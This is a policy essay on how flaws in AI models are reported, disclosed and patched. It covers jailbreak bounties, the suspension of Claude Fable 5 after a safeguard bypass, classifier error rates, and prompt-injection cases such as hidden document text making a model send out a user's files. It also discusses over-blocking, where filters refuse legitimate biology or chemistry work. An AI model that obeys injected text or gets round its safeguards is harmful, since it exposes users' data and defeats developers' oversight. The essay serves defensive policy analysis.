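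The number of reports has grown too. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* described a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, more than 99% of them still unpatched. The model was available to a small number of companies under a programme called Glasswing. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. At that rate, it was becoming impossible to argue with each vendor about whether a flaw was fixed or whether a grace period applied.

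Her team therefore adopted a simpler rule on 13 November 2026. It publishes every flaw 90 days after the report, fixed or not. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team dropped the extra month for installing a patch because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. A vendor that patches on day 83 now gives its users a week before the details appear instead of a month. If vendors still took 52 days on average, the figure the European Commission once gave, the details would come out three weeks before the patch in 2028.

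Vendors raised this danger when the team consulted them, so the limit falls in stages. They also warned that engineers might fix the flaw with the nearest deadline before a more serious one, and that a company that cannot meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich hopes that a demanding but realistic schedule will avoid both problems. It is unclear whether 30 days is realistic for products such as the Brae, whose maker has thirty employees.

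Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) came three days later and covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days before publishing the more serious flaws and 45 days before publishing the rest, down from 90 for both. If a maintainer doesn't respond, the company aims to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will still negotiate longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure or in technical standards that many products share. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not published some serious flaws that were already past the old 90-day limit, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

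### What AI companies accept

Little of this practice has carried over to flaws in AI models. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the revised version of their study of 264 AI companies, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) first checked whether researchers had any way to report a flaw. They took the companies from lists that the market-research firm Gartner publishes in nine product categories. They looked for each company's reporting policy on its own site, in the standard file where websites name their security contacts, on the main platforms for paid reports and through search engines. They found no channel for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment. The others offered little more than an email address.

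Only 18% of all the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies, but about half of the model developers did, and only 8% of model developers had no channel for reporting flaws. Just eleven policies mention jailbreaks, of which three (27%) accept reports of them and eight refuse, so one company changing its policy would move that figure by nine percentage points.

The study measured written policies, and a company may do more than it writes down. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no policy on AI flaws but had repaired one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a week on a report cannot know in advance whether a company without a policy will act on it. She also cannot always tell whom to approach. If she finds the travel-planning app giving dangerous answers, the fault may lie in Osier, which the app's maker does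 not control. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies like the app's maker forward reports to the model's developer or name the models they use.

Researchers also need a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its product in good faith. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI contain one, against 18% of the others. But testing whether a model will help with a weapon usually breaks its terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the safe harbour may not clearly apply if the policy excludes jailbreaks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a proposal by 34 specialists for stronger protections, standard reports and a shared system for passing them on.

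In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published principles for programmes that let outsiders report ways around AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the principles drew on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. The two bodies distinguished programmes that offer bounties for safeguard bypasses from those that only accept reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the advice, a developer should define clearly what counts as success and deal with the weaknesses its own staff have found before inviting outsiders. It should also make each report easy to track and reproduce, for instance with a unique identifier and tools for copying and sharing it.

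The last of these is hard when a bypass works only one time in twenty. The two bodies also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of staff time, and that a programme alone does not make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be and how companies should handle an attack that works on several models.

AISI also reports flaws itself. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how AISI and its US counterpart found weaknesses for OpenAI and Anthropic, with access to non-public tools and details of safeguards. These arrangements are voluntary, and independent researchers have no comparable access.

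### Bounties with lasting secrecy

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

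An embargo ends on a date or when a fix is ready, but these agreements have no end. They may also stop the researcher from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The two companies treat flaws in other people's software very differently. Anthropic will soon publish serious software flaws after 30 days, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it to tell the public about a flaw without the vendor's consent in some circumstances.

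There is a good reason for part of the difference. Someone who learns about a software flaw can install the patch or switch off the program, but a recipe for a nerve agent stays dangerous after the model that produced it has been fixed. Users of a model that runs on the developer's servers also don't have to install the fix, so they have less need of a public warning. This justifies keeping the recipe and the working prompt secret. It is a much weaker reason to conceal that a bypass existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to close it. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can put pressure on a slow developer.

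Anthropic's newer channel for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks is closer to normal disclosure practice. Anyone can submit a jailbreak that works on Claude Fable 5. Submitters sign no agreement and receive no payment. They can report the jailbreak to other developers, and they can publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the channel after the US government intervened over Fable 5. They want the same terms for other kinds of harm.

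Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The two authors name Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose programmes concentrate on conventional flaws such as access to other users' accounts. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He had no coordinator to turn to and could not safely publish, so he could not force a response. This single case does not show how the company handles every report.

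A developer may gain from not answering reports of flaws. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. The CRA counters this incentive in software by requiring manufacturers to accept reports, but it is doubtful that this duty covers jailbreaks.

### Whether a slow fix justifies refusing reports

Google leaves out jailbreaks partly because repairs would take long-term work. In the policy passages that Piao and colleagues quote, it also argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be impossible. OpenAI used a similar argument to keep model safety problems out of its ordinary security bounty, saying that they are not separate flaws that someone can fix directly.

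Google instead relies on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content, which comes with a notice that Google may take no action. Neither option has a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of different questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixing jailbreaks must take a long time, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples.

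The two sides may have different repairs in mind. Training a model to resist manipulation in general is a research problem, while building a classifier that recognises one new trick is a smaller job. But Google's argument would fail even if every repair were slow. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that no ordinary patch could remove, Google's own Project Zero allowed more time and kept accepting such findings. A difficult repair is a reason for a longer embargo, and a company that considers bounties too expensive can accept reports without paying for them.

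The point about the user's own session overlooks users who intend harm themselves. The number of reports gives Google a stronger practical argument. Anyone can prompt a chatbot, and many people will report answers that are merely rude. Duplicate reports can quickly overwhelm a small team, as the Linux maintainers found. The clearly defined scope that the NCSC and AISI recommend would help, especially if a company accepted only methods that work repeatedly on a named class of dangerous requests.

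### Proposals for a shared channel

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their own programmes first. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They could always inform governments and other affected developers. Programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm, and companies would grade reports by a published rubric. Developers would also exchange jailbreak data regularly, and the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement among its members to do this.

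A longer-term proposal is to create a clearing house independent of the developers. It would check who the submitters are, grade each finding with outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would set a limited embargo, and then help the researcher publish and pay her from a fund that the companies finance. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

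Those statistics could put some of the same pressure on companies as a deadline. A company that regularly took six months while its competitors took a week would have to explain itself, without anyone having to publish a dangerous prompt. But the clearing house would rely on money and cooperation from the companies it was exposing. It would also hold working jailbreaks that intelligence services and criminal groups would want. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he knows the present system well and has a stake in outside testing.

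Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared twelve existing ways of reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Only three of the twelve allowed anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, details that developers said they need to find the fault. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

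The free tool FLARE-AI produces one report that can go to many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the user answers yes to the last question, the tool directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the user fills in at least six fields, downloads a report that computers can process, and chooses where to send it. The tool keeps no central store of reports, which removes one target for thieves, though every recipient still has a copy.

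CERT/CC is one of the organizations that receive flaw reports. Its staff review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE number and a public note. A jailbreak could therefore go through the same process as the flaw in the Brae's library.

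The tool was still a demonstration when it was released in July 2026, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) stated in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and a better form cannot ensure that developers read the reports they receive. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a related industry proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, under which an alliance of more than 120 organisations would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and notify the parties affected. The exchange is meant mainly for organisations that have had something go wrong, and would be less useful to a lone researcher who has found a jailbreak.

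### An embargo when no fix can reach the copies

An embargo can work for the served Osier because the company can add a classifier that protects every user at once, and the researcher can then publish. But copies of the released weights that people downloaded last year do not change during a 90-day embargo, and attackers get three more months to find the flaw themselves. An embargo is still worthwhile if someone other than the holder of the patch can use the time, which depends on the flaw.

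Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a document makes Osier send the user's other files to a stranger. Law offices whose contract software runs Osier would be the victims, and they would want to know. The firm that sells the software cannot repair the weights, but it can strip hidden text from documents, cut off the model's network access or switch to another model. Osier's developer has no list of everyone who downloaded the weights, so a public notice is the only way to reach most of them, but criminals will learn the attack from it too.

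A few weeks of secrecy would help in this case if the company used them to write and test instructions for defenders and to warn the hosting sites and the largest businesses that build on Osier. A year of secrecy would mostly keep smaller businesses from learning about a danger they could have reduced. Warning the large firms first is unfair to the others, and each firm added makes a leak more likely. The embargo should therefore last as long as it takes to prepare the workaround, whether or not the patch is ready. Silvanovich similarly urges software vendors to plan measures other than patching in case a serious flaw becomes public before they have a patch.

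A prompt that makes Osier help with a chemical weapon calls for different treatment, because publishing the full text would protect almost nobody who uses a downloaded copy. People who hold a copy to get that kind of help need no warning, and they could already remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Publishing the prompt would still make things worse, since copying a paragraph takes less skill and equipment than training a model.

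Private notice is still useful because companies that serve Osier to their own customers can filter the prompt, and developers of other models can check whether it works on theirs. If a bypass also works on other models, an embargo can end on the day the served models are protected, regardless of the downloaded copies.

Keeping every flaw secret permanently would remove any pressure on Osier's company to make its next release more robust. A compromise is to publish that the flaw exists, which versions have it and how serious it is, but withhold the prompt. Project Zero tried something comparable for software from July 2025, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). But if attackers can use AI to reconstruct a software flaw from its patch, some will be able to reconstruct a jailbreak from a careful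 description of it, so the description has to be vaguer than defenders would like.

The case for publication is stronger when the flaw is a backdoor. Whoever planted it already knows the input that triggers it, while the businesses that run the model need that exact input to block it. Publishing the input could let other attackers use it too, but keeping it secret would leave the original attacker with sole use of it.

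All of this assumes that the researcher can find someone to tell. The developer of an old set of weights may have lost interest in it or gone out of business, leaving only a coordinator to report to. *Policy Pulse* adds that guidance on receiving reports must now take account of fine-tuned versions that nobody controls. A note from CERT/CC could name Osier, but it could not list the thousands of models derived from it, and the makers of those models would have to recognise that the warning applied to them.

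## Fixing a model that its developer runs

The WinRAR patch failed at delivery, but a developer that runs its own model can deliver a fix with almost no effort. It is less certain that the developer has a fix that stops the misuse without spoiling the model for everyone else.

### What a developer can change

Many repairs start with a classifier, because the developer can replace one without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, describes a two-stage classifier. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes on any that look related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block them. To train the system, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to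 resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks generated by automated testers. When someone reports a new bypass, the company can add examples of it to the training data and retrain the system.

Revising a safeguard carefully takes weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's written rules, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. The new version went into service on 7 August and reduced by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model. The company had released the model two months before its classifier was ready, and biology users were poorly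 served in the meantime.

Changing a model's instructions is much faster than retraining it. Developers can add a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before each conversation. Anthropic found that safety instructions on claude.ai, its own chat site, improved how its newest model handled harmful requests. But businesses that use a model through an API usually write their own system prompts, so a fix made on the developer's chat site may not protect them. A clever enough user may also persuade the model to ignore its instructions.

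Retraining changes the model's weights, so the repair works wherever the new version runs, but its side effects are hard to predict. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks and did better overall in Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour. But without the extra filters, it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. A developer that dislikes the result can go back to the older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, unless that version has the flaw that prompted the retraining.

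Banning an account takes effect immediately and does not harm other customers. However, the bypass still works for everyone else, and the banned person can try to sign up again. Bans are most useful against someone who is still working out a bypass, because failed attempts attract attention. The developer must keep records to notice these attempts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company requires customers' data for this model to be retained for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, and admits that the policy has a real downside with customers.

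A developer can route a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A customer whose harmless request is flagged gets a poorer answer rather than none. The method is safe only while the weaker model cannot do serious harm, so the developer has to maintain that model's safeguards too.

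If nothing else works in time, the developer can switch the model off. That ends the misuse and every legitimate use together.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took several of these measures within three weeks in June 2026. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government heard about it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

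In Anthropic's account, the bypass got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. The company then gave the same work to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic thought it was wrong to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to all developers.

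A government official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted a senior official who thought Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. According to the same report, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, a far more serious finding than the one Anthropic described. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

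Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in the order itself. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export control specialists doubted that he had the legal power to act, because the rules do not cover software that foreigners only access over a network. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, and said that no review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

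Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little. It is weaker evidence about the method, which other people might have used to get more out of the model, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself. The government may have known of something worse, but by Anthropic's account the letter gave no specifics and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

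While the two sides negotiated, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and according to the company the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to ban the model while only the old ones were in place.

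The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Besides the classifier, the conditions included three promises by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*: to look for security risks and deal with them, to agree on protocols with the government for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so the return of service does not show that the classifier alone was good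 enough.

No thermostat maker could carry out a recall as fast or as complete as this one. That ease is also a danger, because a regulator may order a shutdown when a smaller step would do. CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. The options range from patching it, to correcting the safeguards more widely, to limiting access to verified users, to cutting off the public. In June the intermediate options were missing. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities, so an order about foreigners shut out Americans as well. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers saw a "kill switch" in American hands and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

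### What blocking 99% of one technique leaves open

The 99% figure is for one method on the day Anthropic tested it. It is not an estimate of how often the classifier would stop a reworked version, or a different method that reaches the same result. Attackers drop a method once it stops working, so a filter's success rate against an old bypass overstates its success against later ones. Anthropic also did not state in its announcement how many attempts the test included, or how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked.

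The rate at which the classifier wrongly blocks harmless requests matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that Osier receives 10 million requests in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

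Fewer than one in a hundred of the requests the classifier blocks is harmful, even though it sounds accurate. Suppose a new bypass alarms the company and it makes the classifier stricter, so it catches 99.9% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The change stops nine more harmful requests and blocks another 100,000 or so harmless ones. Most people would accept that if the nine would have helped someone spread a disease, but if they would have produced code that any search engine can find, the company has blocked the extra harmless requests for no benefit.

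Better training can improve both numbers at once. An 85% cut in false alarms, with the catch rate unchanged, would reduce the 99,990 in the table to about 15,000. Anthropic's 85% cut for biology covers all the requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model, not only the harmless ones. The company checked that the revised classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content but did not publish the catch rate before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser filter.

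In cybersecurity, Anthropic has since changed what it allows as well as the classifier that enforces those limits. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive work than Fable 5 did. It also lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still refuses to look for them in compiled programs, the form in which attackers more often have to examine other people's software. The June bypass had also got the model to find vulnerabilities, so Fable 5.1 may now openly do some of what Anthropic trained a classifier to prevent three months earlier. Neither decision need have been a mistake, because a fix that correctly enforced the old policy can block work that the new one allows.

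### Flaws that take a day and flaws that take a summer

ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, is the best example of fast repair. In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two vulnerabilities in it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), these could in certain circumstances have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought that the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but they then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the model itself, and the whole chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the testers reporting them.

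SecurityWeek reports a second case, in which Zenity, a security company, told OpenAI on 4 June 2026 about a flaw that let an attacker run a hidden agent with access to services the victim had already connected. OpenAI had a fix in place by 8 June, four days later.

Both flaws were more like the Brae's than like a jailbreak. The victim was the user, nobody wanted the behaviour, and at least in the first case the attack depended on ordinary software vulnerabilities. An attack that needs several steps in sequence fails if the developer blocks any one of them. OpenAI has not said which step it repaired, but it could have corrected code without changing the model.

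Strengthening the safeguards against biological misuse took OpenAI much longer. AISI, the British institute, began testing them in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, for example where a faulty configuration let harmful content in or out unchecked. It responded to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by training a classifier further.

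Anthropic similarly let CAISI and AISI attack successive versions of its classifiers before and after it released the models they protected. According to Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, some findings required only an improved filter, while others required a change to the system's architecture. A single legal deadline for fixing every safeguard bypass would be too long for the first kind and probably impossible to meet for the second.

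### Whether fixes hold

Testers often measure safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal bypass, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. By that measure, safeguards improved considerably up to the end of 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed had grown from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models, although they found a way past every system they tested.

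The improvement was uneven. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports it only for the best-defended models and certain categories of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. Requests outside the areas where companies had invested took about ten minutes. A developer can therefore report real progress in preventing weapons-related misuse while its model remains easy to misuse in other ways.

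In 2026 the advantage shifted between attackers and defenders. In January, according to CNAS, Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a new version of its defences, with 198,000 attempts and no universal bypass. In February AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. In April its testers needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. Although it had a specific bypass to fix and an expert tester ready to check the result, a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

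Fable 5's record is mixed too. CNAS, citing Anthropic's launch document, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both claims can be true if AISI's method unlocked only a limited range of behaviour. Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, and it describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

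The hours experts spend finding an attack are an imperfect guide to how long a criminal would need. AISI's testers had inside knowledge of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for them. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack set off so many alarms that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one. But an attacker who does succeed can share the method, and others can then use it without repeating the work.

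None of these tests measures how long a single repair lasts before someone gets around it, which is what a legislator would most like to know. Developers behave as if someone will do so fairly soon. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for success. The attacker continuously searches for new ways to hijack OpenAI's browser agent so that engineers can patch them before criminals find them. Given Vassilev's proof that no finite set of guardrails is enough, this search has no natural end. A repaired classifier is therefore more like an antivirus program's list of known threats than like WinRAR 7.13, because it keeps working only while somebody keeps adding to it.

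### What patching duties would add

If legislators extended the CRA's duties to the safeguards of the served Osier, some duties, such as delivering fixes free of charge, would make little difference. Others would give customers and authorities something they now lack.

A deadline would be useful if it distinguished temporary measures from lasting ones. Osier's company can route a class of requests to a weaker model within hours, while a well-trained classifier may take weeks. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this gap, since officials wanted the model withdrawn within an hour and a half and the new classifier arrived more than two weeks later. Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks immediately and to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak already being used to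 devastate power grids or banks. A legal deadline could start earlier, when the developer confirms that a bypass gives dangerous help.

A deadline could encourage a company to use the crudest filter. Osier's company could comply overnight by refusing every question about chemistry, but then teachers and pharmacists couldn't get answers to legitimate questions. The authority would have to check how many harmless questions the filter refuses as well as how many attacks it blocks, and it might allow a crude filter only for a limited time.

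Customers also need notice. Unlike the Brae's owners, they have nothing to install, but a fix can alter a product they have built. Anthropic tells users when Fable 5 hands their request to another model, and it has warned that the classifiers might change over time in response to feedback. That warning is too general to be much help to a company whose code-review program starts getting weaker answers. A useful notice would give the date of the fix, the kind of request affected and the expected rise in refusals, and it could do so without describing the bypass.

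The CRA's rule that makers supply security updates separately from new features, where technically feasible, suits classifiers well. Anthropic's biology update in August changed the filter around Fable 5 but not the model. The release of Fable 5.1 in September combined a new model, a revised filter and a more permissive policy on source code, so a customer who noticed a difference could not easily tell which change had caused it. A developer that retrains the weights can rarely separate a security fix from other changes to the model.

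The most valuable addition might be a duty to show that old fixes still work. Software engineers keep a test for each serious bug and run it again before every release, so that a later change does not bring the bug back unnoticed. The CRA already requires regular security tests. Osier's company could keep every confirmed bypass, with variations, in a private collection and try them all on each new model and classifier. OpenAI did something like this when it measured its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 illustrates why an outsider should be able to repeat such tests on the version that customers use. The rules would need to let the company retire a test when its policy changes, as Anthropic's did on source code, but the company should have to record the reason so that it cannot excuse any failure as a change of policy.

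A five-year minimum support period would make less sense. A thermostat stays on the wall after its maker abandons it, but once Osier's company retires a served version, nobody can use that version on its servers. A fixed minimum might even force the company to keep running an old model with weak refusals. It would be simpler to require the company to maintain each version's safeguards for as long as customers can use that version, and to announce its withdrawal date well in advance.

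### Pinned versions and resold models

Some customers pin their software to one exact version of a model so that a new release cannot change their results. A hospital might do this after spending months checking how Osier summarises patients' notes. Other customers use an alias, a general name that the developer can point to a newer model at any time.

A customer pinned to an old version can still receive some fixes. The company can put a new classifier around the old weights, and it can ban an abusive account on any version. It cannot retrain the weights without giving the customer a different model, which the customer pinned the version to avoid. If only retraining would fix the problem, the company must leave the old version exposed, put a much stricter filter around it, or withdraw it.

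The CRA excuses a manufacturer from patching older versions only if users can upgrade free of charge and without paying to adapt their systems. Osier's company might charge nothing for the new version, but the hospital would have to repeat its checks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's June advice to customers, listed what a business may have to review before moving work to another model, including its validation procedures, promises to its own customers and industry rules. If such checks count as costs of adapting, the company would have to go on protecting the old version. If they don't, the hospital could lose a model it has tested because a stranger misused the same version elsewhere. Whether the company may withdraw the old version, and how quickly, should depend on the severity of the bypass. A bypass that helps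 with mass-casualty weapons justifies a quick withdrawal, while one that produces insults justifies, at most, withdrawal after a long period of notice.

Resale through other companies' clouds creates another difficulty, because the model may run on servers the developer doesn't own. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own platforms on 1 July, but promised customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only that it would re-enable access as quickly as possible. Greenberg Traurig had warned customers of the opposite risk, that a provider might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer acted to stop it. The firm advised them to search their systems for aliases and fallback rules that could still lead to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

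If a cloud provider only passes requests to servers that Osier's company manages, a fix reaches the provider's customers along with everyone else. If the provider runs its own copy of the model, the company has to send it the new classifier and wait for the provider to install it. A sensible rule would require the developer to supply the fix and the provider to install it by a set date, since neither can do the other's part.

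Responsibility for account bans is harder to divide. The cloud provider knows who its customers are, while the developer may see little more than requests from the cloud. Someone whom Osier's company bans on Monday could open an account with a reseller on Tuesday and pick up where they left off, unless the two companies share information about the people they ban.

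## Copies that users hold and may never update

When Osier's company repairs the model on its own servers, every customer gets the repair at once, but a copy on someone else's machine changes only if the holder installs the update. Users of ordinary software often leave patches uninstalled even when the flaw threatens their own data, so patching duties have this weakness even outside AI.

### Slow patching and fast attacks

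CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers have used, and patches for these flaws are among the most urgent. In 2025, the telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its annual report on data breaches. They had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in the catalogue, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reported. The median time to finish patching a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

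Verizon's analysts attribute much of this to volume, because organisations have more flaws than they have time to patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in the use of AI tools that find flaws. That surge therefore doesn't explain the volume, and it could make the next figures worse.

Moody's, the credit-rating company, found even longer delays. The median was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for flaws with no known attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*), so evidence of real attacks speeds organisations up by less than three weeks. Moody's used February 2026 data from a security-ratings company, which covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Verizon used a different sample, so the two companies' medians shouldn't be averaged or read as a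 trend.

Attackers need far less time. Rapid7, a security company, tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. On average they started three days after the flaw became public, and 71% of the exploitation began within a week, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. For 34 of the 43, the attacker needed neither an account on the system nor a mistake by a user. These figures cover only flaws that attackers chose to use, which excludes most of the flaws that companies publish. But an organisation that took 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers began using on day three would be exposed for twelve weeks.

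Google's security consultancy Mandiant estimated that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), so users often had nothing to install when attacks began. Kutscher also describes intruders who infect routers and similar equipment with software that survives reboots and ordinary clean-ups. An owner who patches late may therefore close the flaw without removing the intruder.

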